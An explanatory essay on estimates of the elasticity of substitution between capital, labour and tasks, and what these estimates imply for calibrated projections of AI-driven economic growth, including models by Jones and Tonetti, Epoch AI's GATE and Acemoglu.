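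Oberfield and Raval instead used wage differences between local areas in the US. A factory in a high-wage area should use more capital per worker than a similar factory in a low-wage area, and because the wage gaps persist for decades, the difference in capital per worker should reflect a long-run response. Using plant data from the US Census of Manufactures, roughly every five years from 1987 to 2007, they found a σ of about 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants.

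Local wages might be high because local technology favours labour, which would bring the identification problem back. Oberfield and Raval therefore also estimated the elasticity using only the variation in wages that they could trace to other causes, such as climate. People accept lower pay to live somewhere with pleasant weather, and the weather should not affect how a factory combines workers and machines. The estimates stayed between about 0.3 and 0.6.

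A whole sector can substitute more easily than any of its plants. When wages rise, the products of labour-intensive plants become relatively expensive, and customers switch to those of capital-intensive plants. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model,

σ of the sector = (1 − χ) × σ of the plants + χ × elasticity of demand

where χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. It is zero if they are all alike and one if each uses only capital or only labour. With a plant elasticity of 0.4, a demand elasticity of 3 and χ at 0.1, for example, the sector's σ is 0.66. Oberfield and Raval's full calculation gives 0.72 for American manufacturing in 1987 and 0.54 in 2007. The aggregate figure therefore depends partly on customers' tastes and on which factories happen to exist, and it can change without any change in technology.

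With a σ in this range, cheaper capital cannot explain why labour's share of manufacturing income fell from about 73 per cent in 1970 to 55 per cent in 2011. Oberfield and Raval attribute the fall to the bias of technical change. But they measure that bias as a residual, so it includes offshoring and changes in firms' profit margins as well as automation.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 when each study has equal weight, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. But imprecise studies tend to report higher values, which suggests publication bias. If σ is really 0.4, a study with a standard error of 0.5 will find a statistically significant positive result only if its estimate is about 1 or more. If researchers and journals prefer significant results, they are more likely to report and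 publish such overestimates. Correcting for this bias reduces the average to 0.5.

The figure of 0.3 that later papers often quote depends on two further choices. Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and studies that use firms' demand for capital to those that use only their demand for labour. They call 0.3 a best guess, with a 95 per cent interval that extends up to 0.6, and concede that best practice is partly a matter of taste. Both the correction and these choices weaken the case for Karabarbounis and Neiman's high estimate, which relies on differences between countries. Gechert and colleagues also cite work by Glover and Short that attributes the high estimate to bias.

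A meta-analysis cannot remove an error that most of its studies share. Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technical change make little systematic difference to the reported σ, which is reassuring, but all the common assumptions could be wrong in the same direction. The studies also differ in whether they estimate the response of a firm, an industry or a country. By Oberfield and Raval's reasoning, the response of a country should be larger, so a model of the whole economy may need a σ somewhat above 0.3.

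Young (2025), whose results Jones and Tonetti summarise, fitted a CES function of capital, labour and intermediate inputs to data on American industries and found a σ of about 0.4 to 0.5.

| Source | Evidence | σ between capital and labour |
|---|---|---|
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | capital prices across countries | 1.25 |
| Oberfield and Raval, single plants | local wages in the United States | 0.3–0.5 |
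| Oberfield and Raval, all manufacturing | plant estimates plus shifts between plants | 0.5–0.7 |
| Young | American industries | 0.4–0.5 |
| Gechert and colleagues, raw average | 121 studies | 0.9 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | the same studies | 0.5 |
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods as well | the same studies | 0.3 |

The evidence that σ is below one is strong, at least for past machines and price changes, but the exact value of σ is much less certain.

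### Short-run and long-run responses

Firms cannot rebuild a factory as soon as wages change, so σ should be larger over longer periods. Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants over time and estimated an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. These estimates leave out the opening of capital-intensive plants and the closure of labour-intensive ones, which would raise the elasticity further.

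Over decades, inventors respond as well. If σ is below one and labour becomes more expensive, labour's share of income rises and inventing ways to save labour becomes more profitable. In the model Oberfield and Raval use to study this response, the resulting inventions reduce the original change in income shares but never reverse it, so the long-run σ lies between the short-run value and one. Growth models that cover a century might therefore need a σ closer to one, the Cobb-Douglas case, than the plant estimates suggest, but this model gives no reason to use a σ above one.

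### Estimates for consumer goods

The standard reference for broad categories of consumption is *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (2013) by Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi. They fitted a model of household demand to American data since 1947 and found that the elasticity between agriculture, manufacturing and services depends on how one defines the three. The elasticity is about 0.85 if they classify each purchase by the final product, but close to zero if they divide each purchase among the industries that contributed to it, so that the price of a shirt goes partly to cotton farmers, partly to the factory and partly to the shop.

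A model has to use the estimate that matches its definition of a good. If AI makes some industries more productive than others, the relevant estimate is the one near zero, because households cannot easily substitute factory work for shop work in the shirts they buy. By the rule of Ngai and Pissarides, a gap of 2 percentage points in productivity growth doubles relative spending on the slower industry in 35 years if the elasticity is near zero, and in about 230 years if it is 0.85.

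Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects*, separated the effect of prices from the effect of rising incomes, using household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. They also found that the broad sectors are complements, but that rising incomes accounted for most of the shift in spending between them. This matters for the Baumol effect because, if people want relatively more services as they grow richer, spending moves towards slow-growing services even when the elasticity between goods is exactly one.

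The elasticity rises as the categories become narrower. Oberfield and Raval estimate an elasticity of about 1 between manufacturing industries, and of 3 to 7 between the products of different plants in the same industry. Nordhaus's estimate of about 0.8 for up to 90 categories of consumption is also consistent with a value near 1 for fairly broad groups.

### From capital and labour to tasks

Few data sets record how much of each task an economy performs, so Jones and Tonetti use the capital-labour estimates to bound the elasticity between tasks. The two elasticities are equal when the list of automated tasks is fixed. But when wages rise, firms also give more tasks to machines, which raises capital per worker further. The measured σ includes this shift, so it is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks.

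Suppose that the elasticity between tasks is 0.3, machines do half of the tasks, and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital. With a fixed list of tasks, capital per worker rises by 2.9 per cent. If firms also automate another 1 per cent of all tasks, it rises by roughly another 4 per cent. An economist who divided the total increase by the rise in relative wages would report a σ of about 0.7. The manufacturing estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 are therefore compatible with much stronger complementarity between tasks.

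Jones and Tonetti choose an elasticity between tasks of 0.3 for their own model. The argument supports a low value, but not 0.3 in particular. If Gechert and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour is correct, the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. The choice greatly affects how much automation can raise output. If people do a tenth of the tasks and unlimited machines do the rest, then by Aghion and colleagues' formula output can reach 27 times its level without automation when the elasticity between tasks is 0.3, 100 times when it is 0.5, and about 2,150 times when it is 0.7.

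The bound also does not show how easily capital will replace labour in future. If machines become able to do many more tasks at nearly the same cost as people, small changes in wages will lead firms to switch many tasks between people and machines, however strongly the tasks complement one another.

Some indirect evidence suggests that tasks are complements. Young found that technical change had made capital less productive, and Jones and Tonetti confirm this with different data. They calculate that in American private business from 1950 to 2023, the productivity of labour rose by 2.3 per cent a year while that of capital fell by 1.0 per cent. Because income shares were fairly stable, these figures hardly depend on the assumed σ.

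The measured productivity of capital has declined, although machines have not been getting worse. Automation can explain the decline because it spreads capital over more tasks, but this lowers measured productivity only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. The decline is therefore evidence that tasks are complements, provided that the capital data are right. Statisticians count a better machine as more capital, so if they overstate the improvement, capital will appear less productive than it is.

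Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of value added in American private business that computers earn. This share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even as computing power became vastly more abundant. They argue that an elasticity below one predicts this fall.

The direction of the change supports them. If computing and other inputs were gross substitutes, both cheaper computing and its spread to new tasks would have raised computing's share of income. But the fall is surprisingly small. If computing power had grown a thousandfold relative to other inputs after 2000, with an elasticity of 0.5 and no new uses for computers, computing's income relative to that of other inputs would also have fallen a thousandfold, leaving it with less than 0.01% of total income. Under the same assumptions about growth and new uses, the actual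 fall implies an elasticity of about 0.95.

An elasticity as low as 0.3 can fit these figures only if computers also took over new tasks fast enough to offset almost all of the fall in the price of computing. Jones and Liu's account of automation and better machines advancing together allows for this. But the identification problem arises again here, with automation as the unobserved bias. Without a separate measure of how many tasks computers do, we cannot use the income share to distinguish strong complementarity with rapid automation from weak complementarity with little automation.

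### Whether estimates from past machines apply to AI

Most of the estimates so far treat capital as a single input. *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (Jerbashian, 2024) separates information technology and intellectual property, such as software, from traditional capital, using data from nine European countries for 1996 to 2020. In these data, traditional capital is a gross complement to labour, while information technology and intellectual property together are a gross substitute for it. If AI resembles the second group, an average over all capital understates how easily AI replaces people.

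This finding is compatible with the falling income share of American computers, because Jerbashian also finds that information technology and intellectual property are complements. When computers get cheaper, they can lose income to software even while the two together gain at labour's expense. The income share of computer hardware alone may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when AI becomes abundant.

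Spending on AI has so far moved in the opposite direction from spending on computers after 2000. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on computing power for AI grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent. The calculation that gave an elasticity of 0.95 for computers gives about 1.4 for AI. The AI estimate has the same weakness, because AI was also becoming able to do new kinds of work, and companies were buying computing power in anticipation of demand.

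The elasticity may also change as adoption spreads. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) model the adoption of computer vision, AI that interprets images. A firm pays a fixed cost to train or adapt a system for each task, so automating a task is worthwhile only if the firm does enough of it. They use an experiment in adapting vision models to estimate how accuracy improves with computing power, and calibrate their model to American data for 2023. In the model, as computing gets cheaper, firms employing 60 per cent of workers adopt the technology by 2035, and the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above one to below one.

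The distinction between switching and complementarity suggests why. Early on, many tasks are almost profitable to automate, so a small fall in the cost of AI makes many firms switch. Later, fewer such tasks are left, and cheaper AI mainly makes the automated tasks more plentiful relative to the others. Labour's share of income first falls and then recovers, because cheaper AI reduces it only while the elasticity is above one. In the paper's March 2026 draft, wages rise throughout, although output is only about 7 per cent higher by 2075.

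These are projections from a calibrated model of one technology, and computer vision can do only a limited set of tasks. If AI kept learning new kinds of work, more tasks would keep reaching the point of switching from labour to AI, and the elasticity between the two might not fall. Still, the model is a good reason not to extrapolate from the first years of adoption, when replacement is easiest to see.

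Online freelance work shows such early replacement clearly. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, report that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent in these markets, while demand for work specific to AI rose. But replacing a translator with a machine is substitution within a task, which models with complementary tasks also predict. It doesn't show whether more translation can make up for less of something else. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses this market to study whether firms replace online contractors with AI, because the tasks there are well suited to automation. For the same reason, a rate of substitution measured there would probably be too high for the economy as a whole.

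### What happens when AI writes the code

Software development offers a more direct test of complementarity, because developers leave records of several stages of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code as people type raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 per cent. The total increase was 140 per cent with agents that edit code under supervision, and 180 per cent with agents that work by themselves. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and finished releases by 30 per cent.

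Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions. Lines of code go into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review), and so on up to releases. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort such as checking and coordination. If the output of one stage rises by a factor G and effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by the factor

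[θ G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when the previous stage delivers 1 per cent more, and ρ is the substitution parameter. (This θ is unrelated to the automation rate.) The relevant σ is now the elasticity between the previous stage's output and the effort of the next stage.

They estimate θ and σ from the completion tools alone, because those tools affect only the writing of code. The best fit is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The table compares this fit with a Cobb-Douglas alternative, calculated here from the same formula with θ = 0.5. Both start from the observed 228 per cent rise in lines of code.

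| Stage | Observed increase | σ = 0.25, θ = 0.75 | σ = 1, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 81% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 16% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 8% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 4% |

The low elasticity fits better than Cobb-Douglas, mainly because so much of the gain disappears at the first stage and so little afterwards. But Cobb-Douglas comes close enough that the conclusion depends heavily on a few numbers. Effects also shrink along the chain when σ is one, so the evidence that the stages are complements is the shape of the decline rather than the overall fall from 228 per cent to 10 per cent. Much of that shape comes from the figure for files, which one might discount if AI simply writes longer code. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and do not claim to have identified the true production function.

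The estimate of σ could be too high or too low. It assumes that people's effort at each stage stays the same. If developers spent the time they saved on reviewing and releasing software, the extra releases would look like substitution, and the estimate would be too high. It could be too low because the data cover only the first 30 weeks after adoption, and releases increase gradually. Teams with more time to reorganise their work might get more out of abundant code, as factories do when they have time to adapt to higher wages.

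*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in Science, reports a smaller effect even on the amount of code. It estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. Much of what AI wrote must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

The number of releases may also overstate the gain to users. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of each month's releases in their first three months did not increase for the App Store, Google's Play Store or Chrome extensions. The new apps may be of low quality, or users may need time to find them. In either case, code has another complement outside the developers' own work.

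A low elasticity limits the gain from each AI tool, but that limit can rise quickly as tools help with more stages of software development. At a σ of 0.25 and a θ of 0.75, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent if AI helped with nothing else. Agents that edit code under supervision raised releases by 20 per cent, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the agents' larger effects to their help at later stages. The elasticity does not determine how many stages future tools will help with.

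## How large and how fast the effects are in calibrated models

To estimate how much output would rise, and when, Jones and Tonetti choose parameter values that reproduce American growth since 1950 and then run their model forward. They have changed these values several times in 2026, including σ, which in this section means the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They used 0.5 for σ in January and 0.3 in March, basing the March value on the estimates for capital and labour. By July they were using 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the paper. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the newest version of the paper on 23 November. Figures without another date are from the March version.

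### What unlimited output of some tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti start with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. In a CES function, Y^ρ is a sum with one term for each task, and a task's share of total costs equals its share of that sum. Suppose the tasks that improve have a cost share of s. Their terms then make up a fraction s of Y^ρ, and the terms of the other tasks make up 1 − s. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as its quantity goes to infinity. Only the other tasks' terms remain, which gives

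new output / old output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives the factor by which output rises. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. The second row represents all cognitive work, assuming that labour earns two thirds of GDP and that half of labour income pays for work at a computer.

| Cost share of the tasks | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
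| 2% (software) | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

When s is small, the gain from infinite software is roughly s times σ/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, this gain is about equal to what the economy now spends on software, and at σ = 1 it would be infinite.

These factors are smaller than the labour limits of Aghion and colleagues because the formula keeps the number of workers in each remaining task fixed. With σ at 0.5 and people doing a tenth of the tasks, their limit was 100 times the output without automation, while the formula here gives only 10 times. The other factor of 10 comes from moving the whole workforce into the remaining tenth of the tasks.

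The table shows what AI would add before anyone changed jobs or built more machines. In the cognitive case, if the displaced office workers all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the workforce in those jobs would roughly double. Output would then rise by 48 per cent instead of 19 per cent at σ = 0.3, and would double at σ = 0.5.

A low σ also means that breakdowns cut output sharply. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two of Jones and Tonetti's results for tasks worth 1 per cent of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 per cent, whereas making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68 per cent on impact. The 68 per cent fall implies a σ of 0.2, since the CES function gives a fall of 39 per cent at 0.3 and only 8 per cent at 0.5.

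Neely compares this to a faulty router that stopped flights across the United States in November. But the calculation covers only the effect on impact, before workers and machines can move into the failing tasks. If they could move freely, the same calculation at σ = 0.2 would give a fall of about 6 per cent.

### How much of past growth came from automation

Total factor productivity in American private business has grown by 1.2 per cent a year since 1950. Jones and Tonetti split this into two parts:

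productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people's improvement at given tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. The second part exists because machines improve faster than people at the tasks they do. If machines get better gradually, automating a task adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when a machine costs exactly as much as the worker it replaces. The benefit comes later, as the machine keeps improving.

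To measure the two parts, Jones and Tonetti start from the 2.3 per cent annual growth in the productivity of labour in the CES function of capital and labour. Some of this growth came from concentrating people on fewer tasks. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year, this adds 1.7/(1 − σ) per cent, or 2.4 per cent at σ = 0.3. That leaves baseline growth of about −0.1 per cent a year in people's productivity at a given task, so they have hardly improved. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because the data are already adjusted for increased schooling. They suggest that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

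Machines therefore account for all productivity growth. Since capital earned about 35 per cent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

"At least" depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks firms automate first are, on average, those with high labour costs. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

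The automation rate of 1.7 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation, because there are no official statistics on how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as assembling an engine, and estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. The estimated average for private business rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023.

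In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. One problem is that the list includes only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. Newer work counts only as a new way of doing an old task, so if people mostly do new kinds of work, the measure exaggerates how far automation has gone.

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines and people improved as they actually did. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, and the Baumol effect would have reduced capital's share of income in 2023 to almost zero, compared with the actual 42 per cent. Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing. At σ = 0.3, productivity growth would have been at least 87 per cent lower.

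| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Lead of machines over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

Automation is estimated to explain more of the observed growth when σ is higher and tasks are weaker complements, because a given automation rate then raises the productivity of labour by more. At σ = 0.5 it explains 134 per cent of that growth, which implies that everything else was making the economy 0.9 per cent less productive each year. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that either σ is lower than 0.5 or ChatGPT overestimated the automation rate.

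The last column shows how much the results depend on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls almost to zero, and almost no evidence remains that automation drove growth. An error of that size would matter more than any of the changes in σ.

The thought experiment also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast even if they had far fewer uses. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that inventors might have turned to other things, in which case the loss from freezing automation could have been smaller or larger.

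### Simulating the next decades

For the future, Jones and Tonetti let the automation rate depend on research. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and the resulting ideas make machines better at every task. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Automation raises output, which funds more research and leads to further automation. New ideas get harder to find, with φ set to −2 and λ to 1, as in the estimate by Bloom and colleagues.

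The model has two calibrations. In the private-business calibration, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have since 1950. In the computer calibration, all machines improve as fast as those in American computer manufacturing, where the estimated lead over people since 1987 is 9.5 points a year.

Past data cannot show what will happen to the last few tasks, so each calibration has three versions. If machines can eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes. If people always keep 3 per cent of the tasks, capital's share falls to zero and growth falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed pace at which people improve. In the baseline version, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and capital's share stays at about 37 per cent.

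With the private-business numbers, these three futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and growth rises only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. With the computer numbers, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always keep some essential tasks.

The projections have changed with each version. In the May slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives later figures than the March paper and renames the computer calibration "Moore's Law Everywhere".

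| Version | Income in 2040 compared with the old trend | Income in 2060 compared with the old trend | Growth in 2040, computer calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% higher | 19% higher | – |
| March | 3% higher | 13% higher | nearly 10% |
| May | 4% higher | 15% higher | 13% |

The middle two columns are for private business. Bayesian Investor also reports growth of 13 per cent in 2040 for the version with σ = 0.2, so the fast case became faster after March even though σ fell. This is partly because of how σ and the automation rate interact.

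### The condition for an explosion

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with an index, Φ. It answers a simple question: if output rises by 1 per cent, how much more output will the resulting research eventually produce? For the baseline version, the answer is

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × [e_L + α/(1 − α) × e_K]

The first factor is the percentage by which ideas eventually increase when research spending rises by 1 per cent, here one third. The bracket is the percentage by which 1 per cent more ideas raise output. In it, e_L and e_K are the direct gains in the productivity of people and machines, and α is capital's long-run share of income. With e_L at 0.5 and α at about 0.36, Φ is 0.95 for private business, where e_K is 4.13, and 2.06 for computers, where e_K is 9.96.

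If Φ is above one, each increase in output leads to a larger one, and growth explodes even with a constant population. Income per person instead settles into steady growth at nΦ/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below one, where n is population growth. If n is 1 per cent, that rate is 4 per cent a year when Φ is 0.8, 9 per cent when it is 0.9, and 19 per cent at the calibrated value of 0.95. The long-run rate is almost useless as a forecast because a small error in Φ changes it so much. It is also a poor guide to growth this century, because an economy with Φ close to one approaches its long-run rate extremely slowly.

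Growth can take decades to explode even when Φ is well above one. In a simplified, single-equation version of the computer calibration, income would become infinite after 23 years. In the full simulation, this takes about 40 years because the economy first has to automate its remaining weak links.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that shows the role of σ directly. With θ again standing for the automation rate,

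Φ ≈ (0.5% + θ/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here 0.5 per cent is the yearly improvement of people and 3 per cent is the initial growth of total output. The table applies the approximation to other elasticities with both numbers fixed. Jones and Tonetti report only the values for σ = 0.3, and the others are new calculations.

| σ between tasks | Φ if machines take over 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | Φ if they take over 4% |
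|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

At the historical automation rate, whether growth is explosive or balanced depends on σ. At 4 per cent a year, growth is explosive for any value of σ, because Φ would be 1.5 even if tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions. The elasticity therefore matters most if AI automates work at about the pace of earlier machines.

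The approximation also suggests why a lower σ doesn't necessarily slow projected growth. With Bayesian Investor's automation rate of 2 per cent, Φ at σ = 0.2 is again about 1.0. Any version of the model has to reproduce the same past growth, so a lower σ requires different values for other parameters. For the same reason, the table exaggerates how much a new estimate of σ would change the forecast. With σ = 0.5 and an automation rate of 1.7 per cent, past growth would have been much faster than it was, unless something else held it back.

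The March calibration already contains such a drag. To match past growth at σ = 0.3, productivity from other sources has to fall by 0.6 per cent a year, and according to a footnote this decline fades to zero in the simulations. Once it has, growth will be at least 0.6 percentage points higher even if automation never speeds up. This is about as large as the whole acceleration in the private-business calibration over the next half-century, so some of that acceleration may have little to do with AI. The amount depends on how fast the drag fades.

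Other critics find the projections far too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement mainly to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 and attributes nearly all of Jones's slow growth to the low σ. The approximation doesn't support that explanation. Starting from σ = 0.2 and an automation rate of 2 per cent, raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ from 1.0 to 1.5, whereas doubling the automation rate increases it to 1.8.

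Bayesian Investor's main argument is about the pace of automation. The blogger predicts that general-purpose robots will match human workers around 2030, leaving bottlenecks such as energy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If robots could do all of these by the early 2030s, a calibration based on the past would be of little use at any σ.

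### Models that start from computing power

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which links investment in AI to the growth of the whole economy, lets automation depart from past trends more easily. Investors pay for chips, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Chips and algorithms together determine which tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI development (Epoch AI, *Announcing GATE*). The pace of automation therefore depends on investment in AI, as it does on the growth of computing power in Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

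The economist Golub, who reviewed the model, notes that its "digital workers" turn labour into something investors can accumulate. He says complementarity between tasks and the cost of adjusting quickly slow the resulting growth. Epoch AI has an online version where readers can change the parameters and see the effect on the projections.

The strength of the first brake can be calculated from the task formula of Aghion and colleagues. The table assumes that the supply of digital workers becomes unlimited for the tasks they can do and that people move into the rest. It shows how far output could rise and how long it could grow at 30 per cent a year before reaching that limit. The middle row uses the elasticity that Tadepalli took from an earlier Epoch AI model. None of these numbers is a GATE projection.

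| σ between tasks | Highest output, half of tasks automated | Years at 30% growth | Highest output, 90% automated | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 4 | 27-fold | 13 |
| 0.61 | 5.9-fold | 7 | 370-fold | 23 |
| 0.8 | 32-fold | 13 | 100,000-fold | 44 |

In reality, growth would slow before reaching the limit. Still, if AI can do most tasks, a model with σ = 0.61 can produce a decade or more of explosive growth, which would end sooner with σ = 0.3. If AI can do only half of the tasks, the boom would be brief at either value.

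*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, gives the widest range of short-term projections, covering 2026 to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8 per cent higher by then, which matches what the median American in the paper's survey expects. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

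The formula for infinitely productive tasks gives a check on the extreme scenario. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, half of that work accounts for a sixth. At σ = 0.3, unlimited output of those tasks would raise GDP by a one-time 8 per cent. Growth of 15 per cent a year must therefore come partly from other sources, such as easier substitution, new investment, innovation or displaced workers finding other jobs.

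In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, although they expect AI's abilities to keep increasing very rapidly. That would be at least twice the recent American rate and well above Jones and Tonetti's private-business path.

### Small effects that do not depend on σ

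Some of the best-known forecasts of small effects come from a different method. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimates the gain over the next ten years by multiplying two numbers:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

This is Hulten's theorem (Hulten 1978). Acemoglu calculates a total gain of no more than 0.66 per cent. 梁 (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, compares this with normal US productivity growth, which has been 1 to 1.5 per cent a year.

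The formula contains no elasticity. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, the economy saves some labour and capital, and those resources are worth what they cost wherever they go next. The elasticity determines whether spending on the task then rises or falls, which matters only if the task becomes much cheaper. If tasks with a cost share of s become G times as productive and resources can move freely, output changes by a factor of

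[1 − s + s G^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

The table applies this to tasks that make up 5 per cent of costs. A 15 per cent rise in productivity on these tasks saves 13 per cent of their cost, so Hulten's theorem predicts a gain of 0.65 per cent, close to Acemoglu's total.

| σ between tasks | Gain if 15% more productive | Gain if ten times as productive | Gain if infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
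| 0.5 | 0.68% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 0.70% | 12% | no limit |
| 2 | 0.75% | 45% | no limit |

Setting σ to 0.1 or 2 changes the forecast in the first column by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Acemoglu's forecast is small because he expects AI to save a modest amount on a small part of the economy. It therefore isn't evidence for weak links, and an economist who thinks tasks are easy to substitute could accept it.

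Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) uses the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Aghion and Bunel dispute some of his empirical choices and find that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with his figure of less than 0.1.

Saving, for example, 30 per cent of the cost of tasks that make up 23 per cent of the economy could produce a total gain of about 7 per cent over a decade. At that size, σ begins to matter, but less than the inputs do. The formula gives a gain of 7.5 per cent at σ = 0.1, 8 per cent at 0.5 and 9.9 per cent at 2. Raising σ from 0.1 to 2 adds about 2.4 percentage points to the ten-year gain, whereas replacing Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's adds more than 6.

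The method is limited because it relies on assumptions about which tasks AI will do in ten years and how much it will save on each. If AI became able to do half of all cognitive work at almost no cost, the share of tasks affected and the savings per task would both be far larger, and the results would depend on σ again.

### What American growth shows so far

American data do not yet show a large effect. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the boom in data centres had raised GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. But about three quarters of this went on imports, which add nothing to American output, so GDP was only 0.3 per cent higher than it would have been without the boom. With the effect of the accompanying rise in share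 prices included, the gain was about 0.6 per cent.

These figures measure demand from spending on AI and spending by shareholders who feel richer, whereas Jones and Tonetti's model is about what machines can produce. Furman leaves out AI's effect on productivity and calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve also find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that the effect on productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

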